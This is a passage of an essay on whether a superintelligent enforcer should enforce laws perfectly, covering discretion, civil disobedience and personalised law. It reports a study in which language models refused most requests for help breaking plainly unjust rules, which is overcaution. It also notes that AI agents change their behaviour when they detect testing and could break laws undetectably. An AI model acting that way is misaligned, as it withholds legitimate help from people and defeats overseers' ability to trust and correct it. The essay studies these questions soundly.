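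Günther points out that older technologies still rely on people knowing and following a rule, the way children learn to wait at a red light. A device that controls the car's speed bypasses the driver's will. Drivers who never apply the speed limit themselves may be slower to notice when the limit no longer makes sense.

### Leniency for some

The main objection to discretion is that officials can use it to favour some people and target others. An officer who can overlook an offence because the driver's wife is in labour can also overlook it because the driver is a friend, or refuse to overlook it because of the driver's race.

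Traffic police in Boston often wrote a lower speed on the ticket than the one they had observed, which reduced the penalty. *Detecting Racial Bias in Speed Discounting* (2010) used the city's speeding tickets to look for bias in this practice, and found that minority officers were harsher than white officers to all motorists, especially minority motorists. This suggests that a driver's penalty depended partly on which officer made the stop, though it doesn't fit the simple idea that officers favour their own group. The leniency was also hard to see, because the tickets gave false speeds. Legislators could not have learned from them how fast people drove or how often officers thought the full penalty too harsh, so this kind of discretion contributes little to the learning that Custers hopes for.

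Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, police stop 100 drivers who have good excuses. They fine 20 in the first neighbourhood and 60 in the second, and let the rest off. If the town abolishes discretion, police will fine all 100 in each. This treats the neighbourhoods equally, but 120 more people with good excuses are fined. If the officers had instead mostly been letting off friends who had no excuse, abolishing discretion would lose little worth keeping. A town would therefore need to know how its officers use their discretion before deciding whether to take it away.

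Removing officers' discretion may not produce equal results either. Chicago's red-light and speed cameras, at close to 300 locations, give officers no chance to favour anyone at the roadside. The Wire's *Traffic Cameras in Chicago Disproportionately Ticket Black and Latino Motorists* describes a disparity that arose even though the city had spread its cameras roughly evenly. One explanation in the article is that the streets need redesigning. If some neighbourhoods have wide, straight roads that encourage speeding, identical cameras will record more offences there. Automated enforcement does not solve this problem, which calls for different remedies from those for officer bias.

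Selective targeting is harder to defend than uneven mercy. In 2020 the Dutch authorities recorded 7.8 million traffic offences. When nearly everyone breaks a rule now and then, an official who wants to punish a particular person can usually find a reason. Perfect enforcement removes this power, because the official's friends and enemies are all punished. Influential people then also feel the effects of a bad rule and have a motive to change it.

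The danger of selective punishment would be greatest with a superintelligent enforcer that had full detection and unlimited discretion. Human police know about few of the offences people commit, which limits what they can use against anyone. An enforcer that detected everything and overlooked most of it would have a record of offences for almost everyone. Whoever gave it instructions could then have it punish critics for offences it routinely overlooked in others.

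### The same leniency for everyone

An enforcer can keep some mercy without the favouritism by giving everyone the same amount. For example, a speed camera that triggers only when a car is more than 10 km/h over the limit spares any driver whose cruise control drifts on a hill. But drivers soon learn about the margin and may come to treat the higher speed as the real limit. The margin also doesn't help a man who needs to drive 30 km/h over the limit to reach the hospital in time.

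Officials can also change a margin much more easily than a law. Under Mayor Lori Lightfoot, Chicago expanded its ticketing mainly by lowering the speed at which a camera triggers a ticket, without adding cameras. The city was deciding how strict the law should be, even though the speed limit stayed the same. Uniform leniency prevents discrimination between drivers, but it still leaves officials with discretion over all of them at once.

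A lottery would also be impartial. An enforcer could ignore one offence in five at random. This would give drivers "a sporting chance" of getting away with a violation, which supporters of a traffic camera ban argued they should have when the Iowa Senate backed it in 2018. But a reckless driver would have the same chance as a desperate one, so the mercy would not go to the people with the best claim to it.

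Both methods avoid bias by ignoring the reasons for an offence, but discretion exists to consider those reasons. A published list of excuses open to everyone would take some of them into account. Custers rejects a right to break the law as a contradiction, and says any such right would have to belong to officers, as a right not to enforce. That leaves drivers dependent on an officer's goodwill, whereas a necessity defence lets a driver insist on a hearing and appeal if a court rejects an excuse it accepted from someone else. The list will never be complete, for the reason Plato gave, so some discretion will remain for cases like Lin's branch. Requiring officers to record their reasons, as Custers also suggests, would at least let others see whether officers treat similar cases alike.

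## Does perfect enforcement rule out civil disobedience?

Whether people could still practise civil disobedience under perfect enforcement depends mainly on whether the enforcer prevents violations or penalises them afterwards. People who practise it break a rule openly and on principle, and many expect a penalty. They want the rule changed, which an officer doesn't do by overlooking one person's offence.

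### Breaking a rule in public

*Uncivil Obedience*, by the law professors Bulman-Pozen and Pozen, takes the classic account of civil disobedience largely from Martin Luther King Jr. and the philosopher John Rawls. In his letter from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, King wrote that a person who breaks an unjust law must do so openly, lovingly and "with a willingness to accept the penalty". Rawls defined civil disobedience in 1971 as a public, nonviolent and conscientious act that breaks the law, usually in the hope of changing a law or policy. In his account, protesters reject one part of the legal system but show that they are faithful to the whole by accepting the legal consequences.

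Other philosophers dispute parts of this. Joseph Raz thinks accepting punishment may help justify a protest, but that a protest can be civil disobedience even if the protesters don't accept punishment. Kimberley Brownlee thinks civil disobedience can be carried out in secret if the protesters acknowledge and explain the act afterwards. For example, if people announced a plan to free animals from a laboratory, they would give the authorities a chance to stop them.

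A willingness to pay also separates protest from ordinary cheating. Imagine that a fishing community closes a bay and fines everyone who fishes there $200, without exception. A fisher who could make $150 from the bay will stay out. Another, who thinks the closure is unjust and would pay up to $300 to challenge it publicly, goes in and pays the fine. But paying is evidence only of how much protesters care and what they can afford, not of whether they are right, and $200 is a bigger obstacle for a poor fisher than for a rich one.

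### When every protester pays

Open protesters already give up their best chance of escaping punishment, so an enforcer that detects everything takes less from them than from people who hide. It would still make protest more expensive, because human authorities often cannot punish a whole crowd. If 1,000 people block a road and the police have time to fine only 100 of them $200 each, the expected penalty is $20 per person. If 10,000 people come, it falls to $2. In general,

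expected penalty = f × K ÷ N

where f is the fine, K is the number of people the police can process and N is the size of the crowd, as long as N is larger than K. A superintelligent enforcer could fine all 10,000, so joining a large crowd would cost each person as much as protesting alone. Many people who would have risked $2 would stay at home.

Graduated sanctions would make protest cheap at first and expensive later. If the first violation costs $10 and the fine doubles each time, ten people who each enter the closed bay once will pay $100 between them. One person who enters ten times will pay $10,230. Campaigns often rely on a few people who keep going, and the enforcer would raise their fines just as it would for persistent cheats. Ostrom thought repeat offenders were dangerous because others might copy them, which is what campaigners hope for. A community that valued protest would have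 to decide whether repeated open breaches should raise the fine in the same way as repeated theft.

Even so, certain punishment leaves the act possible, as it did for the villagers who entered Hirano's closed commons together.

### When nobody can break the rule

With prevention, a protester's willingness to accept the penalty makes no difference, because the protester cannot commit the offence. Custers draws on three legal scholars who have studied rules that work by prevention. Edward Cheng wrote in 2006 about "structural laws", which regulate behaviour through design. Michael Rich asked in 2013 whether the state should make crime impossible, and Timo Rademacher asked in 2019 whether it may. Custers cites Rich and Rademacher for the worry that people may see enforcement as unfair if it becomes too effective. Cheng is more sympathetic to prevention, because leaving people free to break the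 law reduces freedom in other ways. For example, police have no reason to stop drivers for speeding if cars cannot speed.

In *Lecture I*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a society that takes prevention to its limit. Most of its members spend most of their time in a virtual world, where software removes every forbidden option in advance. An attempt to hit someone or steal their virtual property fails, and the system blocks any message that breaks its designers' rules. Lazar doubts that anyone could build such a society, since no software is perfectly secure. He uses it to show that a duty to obey the law makes sense only where people can disobey. Nobody in Pre-Emptopolis has that choice, yet the designers still govern, and people can still ask what gives the designers the right to do so.

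Lazar thinks power should be subject to several limits, including "resistibility", which means that people have reasonable opportunities to resist when other ways of restraining their rulers have failed. Law has provided this as an "accidental virtue", a moral benefit that results from a practical limitation. He compares this to insurance. When nobody could predict who would be unlucky, lucky customers had to subsidise unlucky ones. Once insurers can predict it, perhaps from genetic tests, they can cover only the lucky, and a society that wants the old fairness has to create it deliberately. Similarly, lawmakers had to publish their laws so that people could follow them, which also let people criticise and defy them. An enforcer that prevents violations doesn't need to publish its rules.

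Lazar believes that people should be able to resist even an ideal democratic government, in case someone captures its institutions. He also argues that moral progress requires people to contest rules as well as particular decisions, and that when people could resist but choose not to, they give those in power at least minimal endorsement. This last argument is weak where penalties are heavy, since people who obey out of fear may not endorse those in power at all.

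In Lazar's view, near-certain punishment threatens resistance too, even if people can still physically break the rules. Protesters need to find one another, agree on a plan and reach an audience, and software could monitor and penalise each of these steps. Meeting online also builds less trust than meeting in person, where everyone can see the risk the others are taking.

How much protest a preventive device removes depends on which rule it enforces, because protesters don't always break the rule they oppose. Rawls pointed out that committing treason would be a poor way to object to a harsh treason law, and that citizens may have no direct way to violate a government's foreign policy. They may trespass or block traffic instead. A speed limiter in every car would end open defiance of the speed limit, but drivers could still block a road. If the enforcer also made it impossible to trespass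 or obstruct traffic, it would remove a way to protest almost anything.

People could still protest by publicly trying, and failing, to break the law. Fishers could sail up to a barrier across the closed bay while a crowd watched from the shore. This would show how strongly they felt, but it could not show that fishing there did no harm.

### Rules people break in private

Some lawbreakers want to go unnoticed. Gay couples and marijuana users, for example, have often broken the law without meaning to make a political point, and have depended on the authorities not finding out.

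In *The Value of Breaking the Law*, the security expert Schneier (2013) quoted an essay on why legal reform needs people who break the law. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. Washington and Colorado had recently legalised marijuana for personal use. According to the essay, if the police in these states had identified and jailed every offender since the 1850s, nobody would have used marijuana or seen a same-sex relationship, so the public would hardly have decided to permit either.

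On this argument, lawbreakers learn from experience that the conduct is worthwhile, and the people around them learn that it does little harm. This knowledge can take years to spread, and much of it may spread before anyone is ready to protest openly.

The light penalties that make civil disobedience feasible would do little for people who need to break a law in secret. If an enforcer had recorded every same-sex relationship in 1960 and imposed a fine of only $5, most couples could have paid, but many would have risked losing their jobs, homes or families once others found out. Close monitoring with small penalties, the combination in Ostrom's cases, therefore leaves room for open protest but removes the secrecy that private violations depend on.

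| Type of violation | Many violations undetected | All detected, light penalty | All detected, heavy penalty | Violations prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open protest | Possible, and safer in a crowd | Possible at a modest price | Possible for a determined few | Impossible, except by breaking some other rule |
| Private violation | Possible, often without anyone knowing | Possible, but the enforcer knows | Rare | Impossible |

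### Did past reforms depend on undetected violations?

The essay's dates support its argument less than they seem to. By 2013, Minnesota's sodomy laws had been gone for twelve years, so the public could learn about same-sex relationships from couples who weren't breaking the law. Undetected violations probably mattered more for the earlier step of ending the sodomy laws.

People may also know about forbidden conduct from before the ban. One reader of Schneier's post observed that when a government bans an activity, people must already have been doing it noticeably. Even if a state had enforced its marijuana ban perfectly from the first day, some residents would have remembered using the drug. Another reader suggested that people could try the activity in a place that allowed it. They would need to be able to travel, and this would not help if one enforcer applied the same rules everywhere.

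Lax enforcement may even delay reform, as it may have done with blasphemy laws. A third reader expected Americans to push much harder for sensible speed limits if every violation brought a ticket. The national limit of 55 miles per hour, set in 1974 during an oil embargo, offers a partial test. By the 1990s, drivers on Southern California's freeways broke it so routinely that obeying it seemed deviant. Despite widespread violation, Congress did not repeal the limit until 1995. The price of crude oil had fallen by then, which is another possible explanation for the timing.

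The argument that strict enforcement would push voters to change bad laws works best for rules that inconvenience a majority. Most American adults drive, so strict enforcement of a bad speed limit might anger enough voters to change it. A ban on same-sex relationships affects a minority, and perfect enforcement would give most voters no new reason to object.

Racial segregation in the American South is a different kind of case. Another of Schneier's readers claimed that the authorities enforced segregation laws very effectively, and that few Black people dared to break them until the civil rights movement began breaking them in large numbers. A blog comment is weak evidence of how strictly the laws were enforced. But in the best-known acts of disobedience, King and Rosa Parks acted openly and were arrested. Their example is a reason to keep disobedience possible, but not to leave violations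 undetected.

The legal scholar Charles Black argued at the time that much of this apparent disobedience was only a claim of legal right, because the US Constitution overrides state laws that conflict with it. On that view, the officials who enforced segregation were violating the Constitution, and perfect enforcement of it would have stopped them. But the enforcer would have needed a reading of the Constitution that many Americans did not yet accept, and the protests probably helped to spread that reading.

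Historians would need a large sample of laws, including ones that stayed in force, and an estimate of how often people broke each law without punishment to measure how far reform depends on unpunished violations. A few successful reforms, chosen because lawbreaking came first, are a biased sample, as are Ostrom's lasting communities. The essay's argument is most convincing for private conduct that a disapproving majority knows little about.

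### Penalties that come before the hearing

Reform can also come through the courts, sometimes because someone breaks a rule to challenge it. Kolt warns that AI agents could penalise challengers before they can bring their case to court, and could police online conversation very zealously.

Kolt doesn't give an example of such a challenge, but one could arise over the closed bay. A fisher who believes the community had no authority to close it fishes there to get a ruling. The enforcer immediately fines him and suspends his licence. Without an income he can't pay a lawyer, so he may give up before a judge considers whether the closure was valid. A slower human authority might have let him keep working while the case went ahead. The harm here comes from the speed of the penalty, and the community could delay penalties while still detecting every violation.

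### Protest by obeying the rule

In April 1993, members of the National Motorists Association protested against the 55-mile-per-hour limit by obeying it on California's freeways. Other drivers were furious, but the highway patrol had no offence to punish. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen call this "uncivil obedience". Like civil disobedients, the people who practise it act from conviction, communicate their criticism and want reform. They protest by following the rules in such a literal or exaggerated way that they shock or disrupt.

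American Airlines pilots did something similar in 2012 after contract talks failed. They began filing constant maintenance requests, which the rules required but crews had often skipped so that flights could leave on time. Angela and David Boyter protested against a tax law that made them owe more as a married couple than as single people. Their status for the year depended only on whether they were married on 31 December, so they divorced each December, remarried each January and spent the savings on a holiday.

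The motorists' protest depended on imperfect enforcement, even though they broke no rule and gave an enforcer nothing to penalise. They attracted attention only because nearly everyone else was speeding. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen argue that such protests are provocative because of the gap between the official rules and what people usually do. If an enforcer held every driver to 55, the protesters would look like everyone else.

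The pilots would have the same problem. If an enforcer already made them file every maintenance request, they could not protest by filing more. But the airline would face the delays every day, which would give it a strong reason to change its procedures. The Boyters' protest would be less affected, because it exposed a fault in the wording of the law.

Other protesters use their legal rights to overload a system. In 1966 the sociologists Richard Cloward and Frances Fox Piven proposed enrolling millions of poor Americans in welfare programmes for which they already qualified. They expected the cost to cause a crisis that would end with a guaranteed income for everyone. Even a government that could process the claims quickly would have to pay them. But protesters who tried to overload a superintelligent enforcer with complaints or appeals would fail if it could answer them all at once.

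Uncivil obedience is a poor substitute for civil disobedience in other ways. One person may get attention by lying in a busy street, but won't get any by driving at the speed limit. It also offers little to people who live under an outright ban, since a gay man who obeyed a sodomy law to the letter would simply appear to be complying. And a community could forbid uncivil obedience. Some legal systems limit the abuse of legal rights in private disputes, and an enforcer with similar instructions could penalise people for obeying a rule in a way that defeats its purpose.

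### Who else the gap protects

The examples so far mostly involve sympathetic lawbreakers. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, write that most lawbreaking is self-interested and shifts costs onto other people, as fraud, theft and bribery do. They make this claim while arguing about how developers should train AI systems, and they don't measure it. The fine books of Castellón fit it reasonably well, since they record hundreds of cases of water theft and carelessness. Kazeev and Phan also think large-scale cooperation depends on predictable, uniform rules, so an enforcer that deliberately missed violations would weaken rules that honest people rely on.

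Civil disobedience doesn't depend on the enforcer missing violations, so a community can catch every thief and still leave room for protest if people are able to break the rule and can bear the penalty. Private violations are harder to protect without also protecting theft. The community could watch the canal but not people's homes, but fraud and violence happen in homes too. People also disagree about which private conduct harms others, as they have over marijuana.

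The same gap in enforcement also protects people who defend unjust practices. When a community bans racial discrimination in hiring, some employers may continue it in secret, and weak enforcement helps them just as it once helped gay couples. Others may defy the rule openly and pay the fine, as convinced that they are right as civil rights marchers were.

Rawls tried to exclude people like the racist employer by requiring protesters to appeal to principles of justice that the public already shares. Critics, including Peter Singer, reply that protesters may legitimately want to change those principles. If a superintelligent enforcer used Rawls's test to decide whom to treat leniently, it would tend to reject the protests furthest from majority opinion, some of which might later prove right. Without the test, it would have to treat the marcher and the racist employer alike.

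Custers denies that citizens have a right to break the law, but this does not settle the matter against protesters. Raz also holds that people in liberal states have no right to civil disobedience, and he regards the lack of a right as part of what makes it exceptional. If the law exempted protesters, they would no longer be breaking it, and they could not show their commitment by accepting a penalty. Custers wants civil disobedience to remain possible, with officials enforcing the rule in some cases and clearly declining to in others. A protester in King's tradition could accept that arrangement, and even a penalty every time, as long as the enforcer did not make the act itself impossible.

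## Would a superintelligent enforcer still have reason to hold back?

Many reasons for imperfect enforcement come from the weaknesses of human enforcers, which a superintelligent enforcer would mostly lack. If it can also usually tell an honest error from cheating, some reasons for leaving gaps disappear, but others remain because they concern the rules, the people who live under them or the enforcer's own power.

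| Reason for imperfect enforcement | Does it survive? | What it still supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Hardly | Penalties that are cheap to impose |
| Factual mistakes | Weakly | Quick appeals and reversible penalties |
| Honest error | Yes, as a reason for leniency | A reminder or a very light penalty |
| Badly written rules | Yes, unless the enforcer may also rewrite them | Authority to excuse people whom a rule fits badly |
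| Evidence of trustworthiness | Partly | Some unwatched conduct, mainly to help choose who will direct the enforcer |
| Moral agency | Yes, where violations do little harm to others | Penalties instead of prevention |
| Protection against unjust rules | Yes | Keeping violations possible and penalties bearable, with some privacy |
| Limits on the enforcer's power | Yes | Limits on what the enforcer is able to do |

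### Cost, mistakes and honest errors

Cost is the usual explanation for gaps in enforcement. In *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (2021), Almendares and Gilbert studied what people learn when a state chooses not to enforce a law because enforcement is expensive. If the law is a clear rule, people get a fairly good idea of how little the state can do, and can break the rule to some extent without fear. If it is a vague standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, they are less sure what the state's inaction means and may keep complying.

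If people knew that the enforcer could have responded to a violation without effort, they would probably take its inaction as permission, so a community that wanted to leave gaps in enforcement would have to explain why. Imprisonment would still be expensive even if detection were free, but that is a reason to choose milder penalties.

Even an enforcer that was rarely wrong would accuse many innocent people, because it would make so many decisions. In a city whose residents perform 100 million rule-governed actions a day, such as parking or crossing a junction, an enforcer that wrongly reported one lawful action in 100,000 would make about 1,000 false accusations a day. If 1 per cent of actions were violations and it caught every violation, it would also make a million correct accusations, so only about one accusation in a thousand would be false. But certain detection should make violations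 rarer. If they fell to one action in 100,000, the enforcer would catch about 1,000 a day, and half of its accusations would be false.

A quick appeal and a refundable fine would do more for people whom the enforcer had wrongly accused than ignoring some accusations at random.

Human mistakes also tend to stay local, whereas Kolt expects AI agents that write, interpret and enforce law to share a small number of underlying models, and therefore the same faults. An officer who misreads a parking rule affects the drivers on one beat, while a single enforcer that misread it could fine drivers across the whole city on the same morning. People would soon notice a mistake that large, but they would need someone other than the enforcer to correct it.

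One argument for graduated sanctions would be much weaker if the enforcer could recognise an honest error immediately. Human guards start with a light penalty partly because they can learn little about the offender from a first offence. An enforcer that already knew whether the offence was a mistake could send an honest irrigator a reminder and fine a cheat heavily the first time.

Ostrom's concern about resentment would remain, as would the risk that heavy fines for small excesses make people stay needlessly far below the limit. Neighbours would also see two people receive different penalties for the same act, with only the enforcer's word for what each had been thinking. They might prefer everyone to start with the same light penalty, because they could check that the enforcer had applied it fairly.

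### If the rules fitted every situation

The main objection to leaving gaps in enforcement is that they compensate for bad rules, so a community with a superintelligence should instead improve its rules and enforce them fully. In *Moving Toward Personalized Law*, the legal scholar Coglianese says advances in machine learning make it easier to imagine governments relying less on general rules and more on precise individual decisions.

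A clear rule fits some situations badly, while a standard adapts to the situation but leaves people unsure what it requires. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett predict a form of law with the advantages of both. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands for every possible situation. Anyone facing a legal choice would receive the one command, or "micro-directive", that applied to them at that moment, without further action by a legislature or court.

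Microdirectives could be the basis for perfect enforcement. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) reports that some legal scholars expect law to become personalised and its enforcement automated, made possible by advances in surveillance, communications and data analysis.

In the fishing community, the enforcer could replace a fixed closure of the bay with instructions each morning on where each boat may fish and how much it may catch. In Hirano, it could have let the villagers cut their poles as soon as the vegetables needed them. If every directive were right, there would be no offences that officers ought to overlook and no bad rules for protesters to oppose. People would make fewer honest errors because they would have less to interpret. Violations would do harm without revealing any fault in the law, so the enforcer would have little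 reason to allow them.

*The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, an Oxford lecture by University of Toronto professor Chiao (2024), argues in its abstract that general rules help people work around their limitations. People can retain and process only limited information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and find it hard to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law, and advanced AI systems don't share them in the same way. If AI can do what general rules now do, the rule of law may become less valuable.

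On this view, gaps in enforcement are useful mainly because general rules are crude, so a community that no longer needed the rules would have less need for the gaps. But the people living under the enforcer would still have human limitations, even though the enforcer would not. For example, a fisher who learns each morning whether he may fish can't promise a buyer next week's catch.

Kolt raises the related concern that if law were made at superhuman speed, new rules might appear faster than people could learn them, or demand precautions against more risks than anyone could track. Rules that adapt in real time would also lack the generality and publicity that legal theorists expect of law, and Kolt argues that they would be an exercise of arbitrary power rather than law. Another legal scholar, Mayson, adds that personalised law might deprive people of the shared experience of complying with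 the same rules. These are good reasons to doubt that a better-fitting directive is always a better law, though a community could address some of them by giving more notice and changing the directives less often.

### Who decides what the rules are for?

An enforcer can be very good at applying a rule without knowing whether the rule is right. Suppose a city is choosing between speed limits of 50 and 40 kilometres an hour. The lower limit would add 25,000 hours of travel time a year across the city and prevent one serious injury. The city should keep the higher limit if residents regard an injury as equivalent to 20,000 lost hours, but choose the lower one if they regard it as equivalent to 30,000. Even with perfect data on traffic and crashes, an enforcer could not determine from that data which figure to use.

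A system of micro-directives would need that figure before it could issue any command. In *Tailoring ex Machina*, a response to Ben-Shahar and Porat's proposal for personalised law, Klass argues that lawmakers are unlikely to know their goals and the weight of each goal that far in advance. They work out what they want while considering how to get it, and sometimes abandon a goal as they do. A council that set out to protect its fish might realise how much it cared about keeping its oldest crews only after finding that the most efficient plan would put them out of work.

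In *Why Personalized Law?*, Eidenmueller (2021) associates personalised law with welfarism, which judges policies by their effects on people's well-being. He considers welfarism highly problematic and thinks personalised law should have only a limited role. Someone who believes fairness or rights matter independently of well-being could therefore reject a directive even if it achieved its goal perfectly.

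Even if everyone agreed on the goal, they could still disagree about who should decide how to pursue it. *The Death of Law?* (Endicott and Yeung, 2021) imagines a government replacing the crude voting age with data analysis that estimates each person's intellectual and emotional capacity to vote. Endicott and Yeung, who are law professors, oppose this because they think people should have the vote simply as members of the community. They don't necessarily oppose letting a machine grade driving tests, where the state wants to know only whether the applicant can drive safely.

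They make a similar point about property. When someone dies without a will, Porat and his co-author Lior Strahilevitz propose using the person's digital traces to infer how they would have wanted to divide their belongings. Endicott and Yeung test the proposal by noting that if the aim is to satisfy preferences, a sufficiently accurate system could replace wills too, since people often fail to update their wills when their wishes change. But that would take away people's power to decide what happens to their property, and in Endicott and Yeung's view the law of succession does not exist to satisfy preferences.

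Endicott and Yeung derive these conclusions from two principles. The state should treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves, and officials should be able to show that they act for good reasons on the community's behalf. Both principles apply only in "certain crucial respects", and Endicott and Yeung don't claim to have a complete list of them. The community would therefore still have to argue whether a fishing quota was more like a driving test or a vote.

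Endicott and Yeung defend general rules rather than gaps in enforcement. A community could accept both principles, have people write every rule, and still let a machine enforce each one perfectly. Letting the enforcer write a directive for each situation would make gaps less necessary, but people would lose control over the content of the rules. They could keep that control by writing general rules, but some of those rules would cover people they shouldn't, and someone would need authority to excuse those people.

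### An enforcer that also judges rules well

Suppose instead that the enforcer is better than any legislature at judging whether a rule is right. It notices injustices that the majority misses, gives proper weight to people with little influence and predicts which laws later generations will regret. It would have advised against racial segregation long before the police arrested anyone for defying it.

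A superintelligent enforcer could point out a bad rule before anyone broke it, which weakens the argument that a community learns from violations. But the community might ignore the advice, and the enforcer would then have to either enforce a rule it knew to be unjust or refuse. If it enforced the rule, its good judgement would not help the people the rule harmed, and they would need room to resist as much as before. If it refused, it would be overruling the people who are supposed to make the rules.

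A community might decide to let the enforcer overrule it, just as many countries let courts strike down laws. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argues that people should in principle accept software as a judge if its opinions can persuade readers and regularly win competitions against human judges. That may be a reasonable test of skill, but it doesn't settle who appoints a judge, how long the judge serves or who can remove one who abuses the position, and people care about these too.

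People would also need some way to know that the enforcer judged rules well. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that it is badly wrong about a rule, that the mistake would do 10,000 units of harm if nobody corrected it, and that leaving room for violations has an even chance of exposing the mistake in time to avoid the harm. The expected benefit is then

0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50 units

Leaving room for violations is worthwhile if the extra violations do less than 50 units of harm. If the chance of a mistake is only one in 10,000, the benefit falls to half a unit and very few violations are worth tolerating. The case for leaving gaps in enforcement therefore weakens as the enforcer gets better at judging rules. But the enforcer's own estimate of how often it is wrong is not independent evidence, and the community would have fewer ways to check that estimate if nobody could act against the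 enforcer's judgement.

Keeping resistance possible is a kind of insurance against mistaken rules. The argument for it is strong when a mistaken rule, such as a ban on a minority's religion, could do lasting harm to people who have no other way to object. A community that trusted the enforcer's judgement could still reasonably let it enforce parking rules in full, because the argument is weak for rules that are minor or easy to reverse.

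### How present models respond to bad rules

Existing language models illustrate the difference between recognising that a rule is bad and acting on that judgement, though they can't show us how a superintelligence would behave. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 model configurations from seven families on 1,290 invented requests for help with breaking a rule. Lazar is the philosopher who imagined Pre-Emptopolis.

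Most of the requests involved a rule that the person had a good reason not to obey. The authority might lack the right to impose it, the rule might be unfair or absurd, officials might apply it unfairly, or the person might have a compelling case for an exception. One request came from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords and families. A smaller set of requests, included for comparison, involved rules that were just. A language model wrote the cases, and automated checks were meant to keep only those in which a reasonable person would immediately see the problem with the rule.

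The models failed to help with 75.4 per cent of the requests involving bad rules, either by refusing or by offering sympathy and alternatives that didn't do what the person had asked. They distinguished bad rules from just ones to some extent, helping with 24.6 per cent of requests involving bad rules and 4.2 per cent of those involving just ones. They refused some requests because helping would have required dangerous knowledge, but they also failed to help with 59.6 per cent of the requests that didn't require it.

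The models considered whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5 per cent of their answers about bad rules, and in more than half of the answers in which they failed to help. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise the problem with a rule and refuse to help anyway. This finding is less secure than the refusal rate. A language model classified the answers, and human reviewers agreed closely with it about which ones were helpful but found that it reported such reasoning too often.

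Grok-4 helped most often, with 58 per cent of the requests involving bad rules. But it also helped with 33.5 per cent of those involving just rules, so much of its helpfulness came from being more permissive in general. A small version of GPT-5.4 helped least often, with only 7.7 per cent of the requests involving bad rules. Pattison and colleagues found that the Gemini and Claude models performed best, but no model reliably helped people break bad rules while refusing to help them break just ones.

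The study tested whether models help people evade rules, not whether they enforce them. Refusing to help a tenant get around a landlord's rule is very different from fining the tenant. A model also can't check whether the tenant is telling the truth, so some caution is reasonable even when the tenant's story, if true, would justify breaking the rule. The cases were also meant to be obvious, whereas civil disobedience often concerns rules that many people still think are fair. Still, the results suggest that a community should test how an enforcer acts, not only how well it reasons about injustice.

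Researchers have also studied whether AI can do the work of judges. Kolt cites two papers by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, *Judge AI* (2025) and *Silicon Formalism* (2026), along with a 2025 paper by Jonathan Choi whose title calls off-the-shelf language models unreliable judges. This research mainly concerns how well a model can decide cases under existing law. Deciding every case better than a human judge would not give a model the right to choose the law.

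### Does obedience count if nobody can disobey?

Another reason to leave violations possible is that it lets people choose to obey. Legal scholars including Ian Kerr, Roger Brownsword and Karen Yeung have worried that technology which controls people's behaviour leaves too little room for moral choice. Someone who finds a wallet full of money and returns it deserves credit, but they would deserve none for leaving the money alone because the wallet was locked in a safe. If compliance has moral worth only when people could have done otherwise, an enforcer that prevents every violation also prevents people from obeying for good reasons.

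Endicott and Yeung similarly argue that personalised directives treat a person as an object to be assessed or satisfied rather than as an agent. They call this way of running a society "technological management", a term they borrow from Brownsword. Kolt discusses a similar idea from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a well-functioning legal system use a rule as a standard for judging their own and other people's conduct, as well as to predict what will happen if they break it. Someone whose car sets the speed has less occasion to use the speed limit as a standard in this way.

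The argument is much stronger against prevention than against detection. A person who is certain to be fined $10 can still break the rule. If they would gain $50 by breaking it but obey anyway, they are acting on something other than self-interest. If the fine were $1,000, an observer could not tell whether they obeyed out of principle or fear. So even when every violation is detected, light penalties leave people a real choice and give others some evidence of why they made it.

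The main weakness of the argument is that victims bear the harm. Suppose 100 people a week pass an old fisher's unguarded catch. Ninety-five leave it alone and deserve credit for their honesty because they could have stolen. The other five each take a fish. The fisher has lost five fish so that 95 strangers could earn that credit, and nobody asked his permission. The argument fails for violent crimes, since no one should have to risk an assault to give a potential attacker the chance to behave well.

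Moral credit also probably doesn't always require the ability to disobey. Suppose a driver keeps to the speed limit because she cares about pedestrians, and doesn't know that her car could not have gone any faster. She seems to deserve as much credit as any other careful driver. Philosophers have used examples like this to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even when they had no alternative. Even an enforcer that prevented every crime would leave people free to be kind or cruel, and to keep or break a promise to a friend.

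The argument works best where a violation does little harm, or where the people who might be harmed have agreed to take the risk. A farmer who leaves vegetables by the road with an honesty box accepts that some passers-by will not pay. An enforcer that locked the vegetables away until customers paid would stop the thefts, but it would also prevent the farmer from trusting customers to pay. The same farmer could reasonably want the house fully protected.

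### Whom can the community trust with the enforcer?

A clean record is weak evidence of honesty under perfect enforcement, and this matters most when the community chooses the few people who instruct the enforcer. They can tell it what to ignore, so it may be unable to hold them to the rules. After 20 years of perfect enforcement, honest and dishonest candidates might all have spotless records. The enforcer might be able to judge their characters in other ways, but the community would then be relying on it to choose its own supervisors.

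The enforcer's own good behaviour may be equally uninformative. Kolt notes that AI agents often know when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A superintelligent agent might also break the law only in ways that people can't easily detect. Even years of faultless service would not show what the enforcer would do once it no longer expected anyone to stop it.

Imperfect enforcement limits the damage if the enforcer or its controllers turn out to be untrustworthy. A government that can punish only 1,000 people a day will struggle to control a city of a million that has turned against it. This limit protects people even from bad rules that nobody foresaw. It would be valuable even if the present rules were good and the enforcer judged them well, because a later group might seize control and use the same system to enforce very different rules.

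A deliberate gap in enforcement does little to limit power if the people in control can close it whenever they like. Suppose the community tells the enforcer to overlook every fifth violation. The enforcer still has the cameras, records and means to punish everyone, and a new instruction could end the leniency overnight. Limiting what the enforcer can do offers more protection. If it had no sensors in people's homes, for example, anyone who seized control would have to install them before monitoring people there, which would give people time to notice and resist.

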